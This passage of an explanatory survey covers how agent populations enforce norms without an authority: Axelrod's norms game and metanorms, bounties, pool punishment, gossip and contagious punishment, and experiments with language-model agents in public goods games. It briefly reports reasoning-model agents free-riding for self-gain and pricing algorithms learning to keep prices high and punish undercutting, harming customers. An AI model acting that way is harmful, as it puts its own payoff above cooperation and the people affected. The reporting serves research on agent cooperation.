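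Half of the agents in RepuNet had instructions to be altruistic and cooperative, and the other half to put their own interests first. Without RepuNet, only 9% of choices in the prisoner's dilemma were cooperative by the end, so most of the altruistic agents had stopped cooperating too. RepuNet therefore protected cooperation among agents that were already willing to cooperate. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among purely self-interested language-model agents, notes that RepuNet depends on these altruistic agents.

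Language-model agents may also respond to ostracism differently from people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) compares them with people in an experiment where group members could contribute to a common good or free ride. People contributed more when they could gossip about each other, and most when they could also vote to exclude a member for one round. One of the language-model designs did not reproduce the additional increase from ostracism.

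## Who pays for punishing violators when no authority does it?

In the ostracism simulations, enforcers lost nothing by blocking violators, but enforcers usually do lose something. An agent that refuses to deal with a violator may have to accept a worse partner, and an agent that punishes one may face retaliation. Only the punisher bears these losses, but everybody gains if the violator stops. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* explains that agents who follow the norm without punishing anyone therefore end up better off than those who also punish. Leaving enforcement to others in this way is called second-order free-riding.

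Suppose one agent in a population of 20 violates a norm. It gains 3, and each of the other 19 loses 1. Any of them can punish the violator, which takes 2 from the punisher and 9 from the violator. If one does, the violator ends up with −6, the punisher with −3 and the other 18 with −1 each.

Punishing a violator loses the punisher 2. If it prevents one further violation, it saves the 19 agents 1 each, or 19 in total, but leaves the punisher 1 behind. If it prevents five violations, the punisher ends up 3 ahead, while the agents that didn't punish are each 5 ahead. Agents that copy whoever has the highest payoff will therefore stop punishing, and once nobody punishes, violating becomes profitable again.

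### Axelrod's norms game

These payoffs come from the norms game, which Robert Axelrod published in 1986 to study whether agents would maintain a norm by punishing each other. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the game to check his results and describe it in detail in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

The game has 20 agents, each with two traits. Boldness is an agent's willingness to violate the norm, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Each trait has eight possible values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and starts at a random one.

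In each round, every agent gets one opportunity to violate the norm. The program draws a random probability between 0 and 1 that any given agent will see the violation. The agent knows this probability and violates the norm if its boldness is higher. An agent with boldness 3/7, for example, takes only the safest three-sevenths of its opportunities.

| Event | Agent that acts | Others affected |
|---|---|---|
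| Violating the norm | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 agents |
| Punishing a violator | −2 | −9 for the violator |
| Punishing an agent that failed to punish (second version only) | −2 | −9 for the agent that failed to punish |

After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Agents whose earnings were at least one standard deviation above average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Each trait consists of three bits, each with a 1% chance of flipping when the program copies an agent.

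Axelrod ran this game five times, for 100 generations each. In two runs, almost every agent ended up violating the norm and almost none punished. In the other three, boldness was very low and vengefulness varied. He concluded that the norm would eventually collapse. At first, punishment makes bold agents unsuccessful, so boldness falls. Vengefulness then falls too, because punishing lowers an agent's own payoff and brings it no benefit, and boldness rises again.

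A vengeful agent loses more when the others are bolder. If all of them have boldness *B*, each violates the norm with probability *B*, and a given agent sees a fraction *B*/2 of those violations on average. A fully vengeful agent therefore punishes 19 × *B*²/2 violations per round, which lowers its payoff by 19*B*². That loss is about 3.5 per round when boldness is 3/7, and 19 when everybody always violates the norm.

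### The metanorm

In a second version of the game, Axelrod added a metanorm, which requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. If an agent sees a violation and does nothing, each of the remaining 18 agents may notice and punish that agent. Each is as likely to notice this failure as it was to see the original violation, and its vengefulness again determines how likely it is to punish.

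Suppose all the others are fully vengeful and *s* is the probability of being seen. An agent that sees a violation loses 2 if it punishes the violator and an average of 18 × *s* × 9 = 162*s* if it does nothing. It therefore loses less by punishing whenever *s* is above about 1.2%. All five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm ended with low boldness and high vengefulness, and he concluded that a metanorm can prevent violations if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

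Galan and Izquierdo ran both versions 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had predicted. With the metanorm, agents almost always followed the norm after 100 generations, but in most runs the norm had collapsed by the end. Galan and Izquierdo also proved that the initial conditions make no difference in the long run, because mutations can turn any population into any other.

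The metanorm fails because a successful norm leaves too few visible violations. Galan and Izquierdo calculate that when all agents are fully vengeful, the most successful level of boldness is 4/169, or about 2.4%. Success depends on earning more than others. A violator gains 3 and every other agent loses 1, so a violation improves the violator's position relative to each of them by 4. If all 19 others see the violation and punish it, the violator loses 171 and each punisher loses 2, so the violator's relative position worsens by 169.

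At that level of boldness, the few violations that occur are very hard to see, and an agent that sees one and ignores it is just as hard to catch. If agents become slightly more cautious, those that don't punish do better than those that do. As vengefulness falls, failing to punish becomes safer. When all other agents are at half vengefulness, an agent does better by not punishing unless *s* is above 2.5%.

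If boldness falls to zero, nobody violates the norm, so vengeful and forgiving agents earn the same. Vengefulness can then drift down by chance until a mutant violates the norm and too few vengeful agents remain to punish it.

Small changes to the game made a large difference:

- With a mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, the norm collapsed much sooner. Rarer mutations mean fewer violations, which gives vengefulness more time to drift.
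- When punishing a non-punisher cost 0.2 and took away 0.9, instead of 2 and 9, the norm collapsed quickly and never recovered for long. Galan and Izquierdo consider these payoffs more realistic, since people who complain about a latecomer seldom complain about colleagues who kept quiet.
- When violating the norm paid 10 instead of 3, agents followed the norm in almost all runs. The greater temptation produced more violations, so agents that failed to punish were caught more often.
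- When the program picked two agents at random and copied the one that had earned more, the norm almost always collapsed.

In Axelrod's original game, an agent can gain at most 3 points from violating the norm in a round, but other agents can punish it up to 342 times for failing to punish, taking away 3,078 points in total. Axelrod's result depended on this extreme threat, and even that did not preserve the norm for long.

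### When a metanorm stops the regress

In Axelrod's game, a single trait governs both the punishment of violators and the punishment of agents that fail to punish them, so no agent can improve its payoff by punishing only violators. This avoids the endless chain that a metanorm seems to create, in which agents that fail to punish non-punishers would need punishing too.

In *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, Sobkowicz (2003) gave agents boldness and separate traits for willingness to punish violators (vengefulness) and willingness to punish those who don't punish violators (meta-vengefulness). When all 2,000 agents could observe each other, meta-vengefulness fell to zero, because acting on it lowers an agent's payoff and nobody punishes an agent for lacking it.

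The norm could survive anyway in these simulations. Mutation occasionally produced an agent that punished non-punishers, and a single such agent could threaten the whole population. Agents stayed vengeful if the penalty for not punishing was larger than what they lost by watching for violations. But this requires one agent to watch 1,999 others and punish any of them, and real enforcers lack that unlimited capacity.

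Most agents in a large network can observe only a few neighbours, and Sobkowicz found that groups of violators then survive even where the penalty is larger than the gain. In his model, only the first neighbour to notice a violation punishes it. If the penalty is *P* and each of *N* neighbours has a probability *v* of noticing and punishing, the expected penalty is

*P* × (1 − (1 − *v*)<sup>*N*</sup>).

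With a penalty of 20 and *v* at 0.1, a violator with 20 neighbours expects to lose 17.6, while one with five expects to lose 8.2. A violation that gains 10 is therefore worthwhile only in the smaller neighbourhood. When Sobkowicz required two or three neighbours to act together, agents began violating the norm for smaller gains.

A metanorm can therefore stop the regress if agents that punish violators also punish agents that fail to do so, if these failures are visible, and if the expected penalty for not punishing is larger than what an agent loses by punishing. A designer who builds all the agents can program them to link the two kinds of punishment. In an open system, somebody can always build an agent that punishes only violators, or one that punishes nobody.

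### Paying the punishers

Punishment doesn't need a metanorm if enforcers earn enough from it to cover their costs. Sobkowicz also tested bounties, which give part of the violator's fine to the agents that could have caught it. With a fine of 20 and a bounty of 5%, an enforcer that doesn't have to share receives 1 for each violator. Five violators in its neighbourhood would bring in 5, while keeping watch costs 2. Alechina and colleagues propose token payments to monitors, which work on a similar principle.

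Larger bounties made agents more vengeful but also bolder. The most successful agents broke the norm themselves and collected bounties for punishing others. An enforcer whose only income is bounties earns nothing once everybody complies, so it has to stop watching for violations or find another income.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents in a game that rewards punishment in much the same way. The agents collect berries. One kind is poisonous, but the poison takes effect so late that the agents struggle to learn which. In one version of the game, when an agent eats the poisonous berry, the others see it change colour. An agent loses 20 in reward when it punishes another, but if the target has the violator's colour, the punisher receives the 35 that the target loses. Punishing a violator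 therefore brings a net gain of 15, so the second-order problem never arises.

In another version, agents also changed colour after eating a particular harmless berry. This pointless rule helped them learn sooner, and more reliably, to punish violations and avoid both berries, because it gave them more violations to practise on. Higher temptation in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations also supported enforcement by giving agents more occasions to punish.

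### Paying into a punishment fund

Agents can pay someone else to punish violators. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, call this pool punishment and compare it with peer punishment, in which each agent punishes violators at its own expense. Pool punishers pay into a fund before they know whether anyone will break the norm. The fund reveals who has paid, although it looks more wasteful than peer punishment because it costs the same even when there is nobody to punish.

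When everybody follows the norm under peer punishment, agents that would punish a violator behave the same as agents that would not. Nobody can therefore penalise those that would not, the second-order free riders, and their numbers can grow by chance until violators can return safely.

Sigmund and colleagues use a public goods game, in which agents can contribute to a common project. In their main example, each agent in a group of five can contribute 1. The game triples each contribution and divides it among the other four, so everybody earns 2 if all contribute. Agents can also pay 0.7 into the punishment fund, and each payment adds 0.7 to every violator's fine. An agent that stays out of the project earns 1.

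Suppose four members contribute to the project and pay into the fund. The table shows what the fifth can earn, depending on whether the fund fines only agents that don't contribute or also those that don't pay into it.

| Choice of the fifth agent | Fines only for not contributing | Fines for not paying into the fund too |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes and pays into the fund | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Contributes but doesn't pay into the fund | 2 | −0.8 |
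| Contributes nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stays out | 1 | 1 |

If the fund punishes only agents who don't contribute, the fifth agent does best by contributing and letting the others finance the fund, but if it also punishes those who don't pay into it, the fifth agent does best by paying. Agents need no further rule to make them support the fine for not paying, because a single payment finances both fines.

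Sigmund and colleagues then let agents copy others that earned more and occasionally try a different strategy at random. When agents copy reliably and experiment very rarely, the model predicts that pool punishers make up only a seventh of the population in the long run if the fund doesn't punish non-payers, but almost all of it if the fund does. With only peer punishment available, about 94% of a population of 100 become peer punishers, whether or not agents who don't punish are fined. When both kinds of punishment are available, pool punishers win if non-payers are fined, and peer punishers win otherwise.

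The fund makes cooperation more stable but reduces each agent's income from 2 to 1.3. Peer punishers keep the full 2 while everybody contributes, but second-order free riders sometimes spread among them, followed by violators, and the agents have to establish cooperation again.

Neither kind of punishment develops in the model if every agent has to take part in the project. The population then consists only of violators, who earn nothing, and a lone punisher can't do better. If agents can stay out and earn 1, violators begin to leave. A few contributors can then start a new project and earn more than those outside, which gives punishers another chance to become established.

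*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model on people in groups of five. Eight of the groups could use both kinds of punishment. After ten rounds of the main game, the experimenters began punishing those who contributed to the project but did not support punishment. In the last ten rounds, most members of a group paid into the punishment fund 87.5% of the time. Three or more members never punished others directly in the same round.

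Participants paid heavily for this stability. Each would have earned €1.05 per round if everybody contributed and nobody paid for punishment. If everybody also paid into the fund, that fell to €0.55, only slightly more than the €0.40 for staying out. The experimenters introduced the fines for non-payers, so the results show that people will support a fund that can impose such fines, but not that they would create one.

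Pool punishment gives agents a reason to create and fund their own third-party enforcer. Sigmund and colleagues show that it can develop without an authority imposing it, but they leave open how agents would set up the enforcer and who would stop it from abusing its power. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) report in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* that, in earlier models, pool punishment rarely emerged in very large populations because of second-order free riders. They propose starting with a fund that rewards cooperation, including payments into the punishment fund. In their model, the rewards disappear once pool punishers have taken over.

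### Do language-model agents punish?

Language models have learned from human writing, so they might punish violators even at a loss to themselves, as people do, or they might calculate that punishing isn't worth the loss. Researchers have mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents at a time play a 15-round public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's project. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members.

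Each member of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to keep or spend on others. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and a token spent on a punishment took away three. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if all seven joined this group and contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed. Agents saw what others had done but not who they were, because the game shuffled their names every round.

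The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment that used a similar game. Models labelled "reasoning" work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
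| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

All the models preferred rewards to punishments, while people preferred punishments. The reasoning models contributed less than the others, and contributions among o1-mini agents eventually fell to zero. These agents often explained that they could earn more by contributing nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. But they ran o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini only once each, and the other models five times.

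Punishment did not distinguish the cooperative models from the rest. GPT-4o agents never punished anybody and earned the most, at 48 tokens per round. Agents using o3-mini at high effort had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards and earned 37 tokens per round, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed or imposed sanctions.

Llama agents may have contributed because they expected rewards or feared punishment, or simply because they were inclined to. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes testing this by removing the agents' ability to reward or punish one another and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. The agents' choice between a group with sanctions and one without doesn't settle the question, because those that choose sanctions may already be more cooperative.

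Anagnou and Salge also mention a 2024 study that reported language models enforcing metanorms, and an experiment with simpler learning algorithms that set prices. Those algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war. Agents can therefore learn to punish without being told to when punishment protects their own profits, although the norm they enforced in this case would have harmed customers.

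A punishment option can also fail to increase cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a four-player, ten-round public goods game. In some games, players could pay to punish others after seeing their contributions. This option increases contributions among people, but it slightly lowered them among the models.

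Teo found that the models generally chose a level of contribution and, unlike people, did not adjust it to events in the game. Human contributions declined over the rounds in games without punishment, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models also did not contribute less in a final round announced in the instructions, although nobody could punish them in a later round. Agents that don't adjust to events may not respond to a threat of punishment either.

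### Would agents write punishment into their own rules?

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules that an outside program designed for them. All the agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and played in groups of six. In one condition, agents began without rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two, and the group adopted those that won a majority vote. In another, agents played the whole game under the best set of rules that a search program had found by testing many sets in advance.

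They tested both methods in a public goods game, a trading game and a game in which agents gathered resources on a grid. In the public goods game, each agent had 10 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.5 before dividing them among all players. An agent could spend a token to take three from another.

The search program's rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens every round and to spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less. If all six agents contribute everything, each earns 15 tokens. An agent that contributes nothing while the others contribute everything earns 22.5, a gain of 7.5 before punishment. Three punishers would take away 9, which is enough to deter it. If agents obey these rules, there is no second-order free-riding, because every agent must punish.

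None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed that agents pay to punish one another. One of their rules did set a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but someone would still have to impose it. Niranjani and colleagues think that agents are reluctant to write rules that penalize themselves. The agents may also have overlooked the option. Only ten of the 30 groups were playing the public goods game.

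The search program's rules produced better results in the public goods game and on the grid, and about the same results in trading. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the difference to punishment. But they did not test the same rules without punishment, and an instruction to contribute everything might work well without it if agents usually follow instructions.

Punishment can also keep a harmful norm in place. Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that it multiplied contributions by 0.75, so every token contributed lost a quarter of its value. They compared the groups on a score that combines productivity, survival and harm.

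| Rules | Score when contributions grow by half | Score when contributions lose a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Written by the agents | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Designed by the search program | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The search program's rules went from best to worst when conditions changed, because they still required agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't. Agents that wrote their own rules knew about the change and could adapt to it. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with rules from a search program and letting agents amend them as conditions change. But these agents could also vote to abolish the duty to punish, since punishing uses up their own resources.

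## Does self-enforcement survive in a large population?

The ostracism papers recommend self-enforcement for large systems because a third party becomes overwhelmed. Many economists expect the opposite. Their reasoning starts from how rarely two agents in a large population meet again, which leaves a victim few chances to retaliate. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, models traders separated by distance and finds that they all deal honestly only if their world is small enough, and that outside enforcement becomes useful only once that world is large.

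### When only the victim retaliates

Suppose that *n* agents form new random pairs every round and play the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Any two agents then meet in a given round with probability 1/(*n* − 1). Let δ be an agent's discount factor, the value to it of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the chance that the agent is still in the system next round.

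As before, cheating an abiding partner gains an agent 2, and each later meeting in which the victim retaliates costs it 2. With random partners, that loss averages 2/(*n* − 1) per round. All future rounds together are worth δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ) times as much as one round, so retaliation deters when

2/(*n* − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The required δ is 1/2 with two agents, as in the earlier calculation for a fixed pair, 0.9 with 10 agents, and 0.999 with 1,000. If δ is the chance of staying in the system, an agent must expect to stay for at least *n* − 1 more rounds, the average wait before it meets the victim again. The same condition applies to an agent that plans to cheat everybody once, because each victim retaliates separately.

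Wolitzky's (2022) survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, gives the same condition in a more general form: retaliation between pairs works if (1 − δ) × *n* is small. Language-model agents seem to face a similar difficulty, since Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play supported much less cooperation when partners kept changing.

### When victims warn others

Now suppose that gossip about a violation reaches a share φ of the population, and that everybody who hears it violates the norm against the violator from then on. The violator meets an informed agent with probability φ in each round, so it loses 2φ per round. The condition becomes

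2φ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + φ).

The size of the population no longer appears in the condition, but it determines how many agents have to hear the news.

| Share that hears | Smallest discount factor | Informed agents out of 1,000 | Informed agents out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 10 | 10,000 |

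Patient agents need less gossip, but the amount per agent still grows with the population. If agents have a discount factor of about 0.99 and 10 interactions a day, and 1% of interactions involve a violation, a population of 1,000 has 50 violations a day. It needs about 500 messages a day, or one for every two agents. A population of a million has 50,000 violations a day, and 10,000 agents must hear about each one. That makes 500 million messages a day, or 500 per agent. But a third party that inspects interactions at random needs one check per agent per day in both populations.

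*Two-Tier Market Institutions* (Dixit, 2004) describes how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in medieval North Africa, spread news of cheating by writing individual letters. More traders meant more letters to write, and the reader had to know the writer well enough to trust the letter. When new areas opened to trade, the Maghribis looked for other Maghribis to act as their agents there, although dealing with outsiders would have been very profitable if they could have trusted them. Dixit thinks modern technology has largely removed the work of reaching more people, but not the problem of keeping information accurate in a large group. He notes that eBay had to add more formal methods to its voluntary ratings as it grew.

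Gossip also takes time to spread. If every informed agent told one new agent per round, the number of informed agents would double each round, reaching 1,000 in about 10 rounds and a million in about 20. Even if nobody acted on the news for 20 rounds, a violator with a discount factor of 0.9 would then lose about 2.2, slightly more than its gain. Real gossip would be slower, because informed agents increasingly meet others who already know. Wolitzky finds that this kind of gossip can support cooperation if (1 − δ) × log *n* is small, a much weaker requirement than the one for retaliation between pairs. But partners in that model pass on their opinion of every other agent whenever they meet, so each conversation gets longer as the population grows.

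These calculations assume that agents recognise each other, report honestly, make no mistakes and can't return under new names. They also assume that victims want to report, which Ali and Miller showed to be doubtful. On the other hand, informed agents could refuse to deal with the violator. A violator that found no other partner that round would lose 3 instead of 2, so slightly less patient agents would still comply.

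### Contagious punishment

Agents that can't recognise each other can't single out a violator, but they can punish everybody. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* describes this as how large groups can enforce norms when they know little about past behaviour, whereas small groups can exclude the violator. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation this way even if each agent knows only what has happened to it.

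Under Kandori's strategy, every agent follows the norm until it cheats or is cheated, and then it cheats forever. Suppose A cheats B. In the next round, A and B both cheat their new partners, C and D. The round after that, four agents cheat, and the number keeps roughly doubling. Eventually every agent is cheating, and A earns 1 per round when it could have kept earning 3.

A still profits at first, because it earns 5 from every partner that the contagion has not yet reached. It starts to lose when more than half of its possible partners are violating the norm, which takes about 10 rounds in a population of 1,000 and 20 in a population of a million. With the payoffs used here, a discount factor of about 0.93 is enough to deter A in the smaller population and about 0.97 in the larger one. Contagion can therefore deter a far less patient agent than retaliation by one victim can.

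Getting B to pass the punishment on is harder. In the lecture notes *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) points out that B may prefer to keep abiding after A has cheated it, because hardly any other agents are violating the norm yet and B can slow the contagion by not joining in. Kandori's strategy overcomes this only if an agent loses enough by abiding when its partner violates. That loss is only 1 in the prisoner's dilemma used here, and Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

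Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solves the problem by making the punishment milder. After each round, all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to abiding. Ellison sets the chance of this reset so that an agent is indifferent between starting a contagion and abiding. An agent that has already met a violation then prefers to violate too, because one more violator makes less difference when others are already spreading the contagion.

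If agents have no shared random number, Ellison divides the rounds among several separate games. For example, rounds 1, 11 and 21 could belong to one game and rounds 2, 12 and 22 to another. A violation in round 1 then affects behaviour only every tenth round, which also makes the punishment milder. Both methods work for any prisoner's dilemma if agents are patient enough.

### Errors and faulty agents

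Under Kandori's original strategy, one mistake has the same effect as a deliberate violation. If each agent violates the norm by mistake once in 10,000 rounds, a population of 1,000 has its first mistake after about 10 rounds, and 10 rounds later most agents are violating the norm permanently. In a population of a million, about 100 agents make a mistake in the first round.

Ellison's amnesty makes cooperation much less fragile, because each mistake causes only a temporary breakdown. But Wolitzky points out that this holds for a population of a given size as mistakes become very rare, not for a growing population with a constant error rate. Suppose each agent makes a mistake once in a million rounds and an amnesty ends each breakdown after 50 rounds on average. A population of 1,000 goes about 1,000 rounds between breakdowns, so about 95% of its rounds are free of punishment. A population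 of a million averages one mistake per round, so it is almost never free of punishment.

Agents that always violate the norm cause more trouble than occasional mistakes, because an amnesty doesn't change what they do. Wolitzky describes a result he proved with Sugaya for populations whose members can't recognise each other. If every agent has even a small independent chance of always violating the norm, cooperation almost disappears once the population is large enough, however patient the other agents are.

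For example, if each of a million agents has a 1% chance of being faulty, about 10,000 will be, and the exact number will typically differ from that by about 100. Nobody can tell whether there are 10,000 violators or 10,001. The others therefore behave almost the same whether or not a particular agent violates the norm, so that agent does better by violating it. But in a population of 20, there is an 82% chance that no agent is faulty, so a single violation is easy to notice.

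Recognising partners doesn't solve this problem by itself. Sugaya and Wolitzky also studied agents that know whom they are dealing with but learn only from their own interactions. Two such agents can still retaliate against each other if they meet often enough, but in populations too large for that, no other strategy supports much cooperation either. Each round, an agent learns only whether its partner complied, so it needs about *n* rounds to learn about *n* agents. Telling everybody the average level of compliance doesn't help, because an average doesn't identify the violators. Gossip helps because each agent can learn about many others in a single meeting.

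Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, measure how much cooperation is lost when honest interactions sometimes fail. In their model, agents see each other's past successes and failures, but not who caused a failure. A parcel the post office loses looks the same as one the seller never sent. Under the best strategy they find, an agent has some chance of becoming an outcast after each failure. Others then break the norm when dealing with the outcast, which produces another failure and may turn an innocent partner into an outcast too.

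The table applies their formula to games in which two agents each earn 2 more when both abide than when both violate. It shows the largest possible share of interactions in which both abide.

| Gain from cheating an abiding partner | 95% of honest interactions succeed | 90% of honest interactions succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 92% |
| 1 | 88% | 69% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

The prisoner's dilemma used here is in the last row, so any failures would rule out cooperation in this model. That result partly reflects an assumption that two partners never both violate the norm when abiding by it would be stable and better for both, which excludes some punishments. Fixed partners also lose cooperation through failures, but more slowly, because their punishment doesn't spread to others. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is relatively better suited to dealings where an agent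 gains little by cheating.

### Dealing with strangers who have records

Dealing with a stranger is less risky if its record is visible, though how much this helps depends on what the record contains. Kandori's second result is that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with its behaviour according to fixed rules. Wolitzky's survey covers versions of this result that hold even in an infinite population, where two agents never meet twice.

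Suppose a record shows only how often an agent has violated the norm, and one more violation reduces the agent's future earnings by *R*. To stop the agent from cheating partners with good records, *R* must be at least 2. But the agent is also supposed to punish partners with bad records by violating the norm against them. When they violate it too, the agent gains only 1 by punishing them, so it will do so only if *R* is at most 1. No value of *R* meets both conditions, and Wolitzky reports that in games like this one, such records can't support cooperation in any equilibrium where each agent strictly prefers its own strategy.

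One solution is for the record to also show what the partner did, so that punishing a violator doesn't count against the punisher. Another is to let agents refuse to deal. An agent gains nothing by refusing a partner that would have abided, so the record doesn't have to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Besides sparing the victim from breaking the norm, refusal therefore requires a less detailed record than retaliation does in a large population.

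Agents may also try to escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Wolitzky cites work by Friedman and Resnick in which established agents sometimes violate the norm when dealing with newcomers, who must still follow it. This makes returning under a new name less attractive to violators, but honest newcomers face the same treatment.

### Why middle-sized populations may do worst

In Dixit's 2003 model, as described in his lecture notes *Economic Governance 2* (2007), traders sit around a circle, where distance can be social or economic as well as geographic. In each of two periods, every trader meets a random partner, who is more likely to be nearby, but trade with distant partners is more valuable. If a trader cheats in the first period, the second partner may hear about it and treat the cheat less well. People far from the victim are less likely to hear.

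Traders are more willing to cheat distant partners, because news of the cheating then starts far from the people they are likely to meet next. On a small circle, the news travels far enough to prevent cheating. Once the circle exceeds a critical size, traders start to cheat those farthest away.

Further growth can also destroy honesty between traders who used to deal fairly. Suppose P and Q are neighbours in a circle of exactly the critical size, on the side opposite a trader called O. If O cheats P, Q is almost certain to find out. If newcomers then join between P and Q, the two are still the same distance from O but farther apart, so Q is less likely to hear that O cheated P, and O risks less by cheating. The newcomers also give O a reason to stay honest, since O could lose valuable trade with them, but Dixit's numerical calculations suggest that this effect is usually smaller.

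Outside enforcement keeps everybody honest in the model, at a fixed cost per unit of the circle's length. The cost per trader therefore doesn't fall as the circle grows, but the benefit rises because a larger world contains more of the valuable long-distance trades that traders can't protect by themselves. Traders do worst in worlds that are too large to govern themselves but too small for outside enforcement to be worth paying for. Even a very large world with outside enforcement may do worse than a small one that governs itself. Dixit notes that the model compares worlds of different sizes and doesn't show how a growing community would move from one system to the other.

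*Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* explains the same shift more simply. Laws and courts have a fixed cost, while the cost of watching and informing one another rises as a community grows, so formal enforcement eventually becomes more efficient.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the fixed cost of a third party can leave medium-sized populations without a worthwhile form of enforcement. Suppose that agents have a discount factor of 0.95, so retaliation by the victim works for up to 20 agents. A third party that costs 1,000 a day could enforce the norm instead. An agent with 10 interactions a day earns 20 more if everybody abides than if everybody violates, so the total gain exceeds the third party's cost only above 50 agents. Populations of 21 to 50 would gain nothing from either kind of enforcement. If the discount factor were 0.99, retaliation would work for up to 100 agents,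 including these populations.

### Experiments on group size

Experiments with people suggest that what members can observe matters more than group size, at least in small groups. In *Punishing Free-Riders*, Carpenter (2007) compared groups of five and ten people who could contribute to a common project and pay to punish each other. The larger groups contributed no less, because their members punished almost as much. Contributions fell when each person could monitor only some of the others. But ten people are still few enough for everyone to follow what the rest are doing, so the results are weak evidence about groups of hundreds.

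Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, had groups of four people play a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners for an uncertain number of rounds. People often cooperated even when they couldn't identify their partners, and they cooperated more when they could pay to punish a partner directly. They preferred responding to particular cheaters over turning against the whole group, which is what contagious punishment requires. A group of four is a favourable case for contagious punishment, because the defections that a violation sets off reach the violator within a few rounds.

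Field evidence suggests that enforcement depends on the ties between people as well as their number. Wolitzky describes a study by Miguel and Gugerty of schools and wells in rural western Kenya. Ethnically diverse areas had less school funding and worse-maintained wells, and the minutes of their school committees recorded fewer sanctions and less verbal pressure on people who didn't contribute. Miguel and Gugerty think people can sanction others in their own ethnic group because they share information and owe each other favours, but that these ties rarely extend to other groups. A community can therefore have trouble enforcing a norm even if it isn't especially large.

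### Large populations of AI agents

In *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for signs of self-enforcement on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. They scored each post by counting phrases used to tell others to do something, and used fixed rules to identify replies in which agents discouraged or cautioned against a post's proposal.

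About 18% of posts contained at least one directive phrase. The odds that a reply was corrective rose by about 14% with each standard deviation increase in a post's directive language score. In 32 discussions where a change was measurable, directive language tended to decline after the first corrective reply, but the average decline was not statistically significant. Corrected agents also did not use significantly less directive language in their next 5, 10 or 20 contributions.

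The study measures wording, so it can't show whether agents enforced a norm. A post full of instructions may break no rule, and a cautious reply doesn't penalize its target. The study also doesn't compare populations of different sizes. The archive contains 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, so at least 85% of the posts have no comment in it. If other agents were supposed to notice and correct bad posts, most posts would have received no visible correction.

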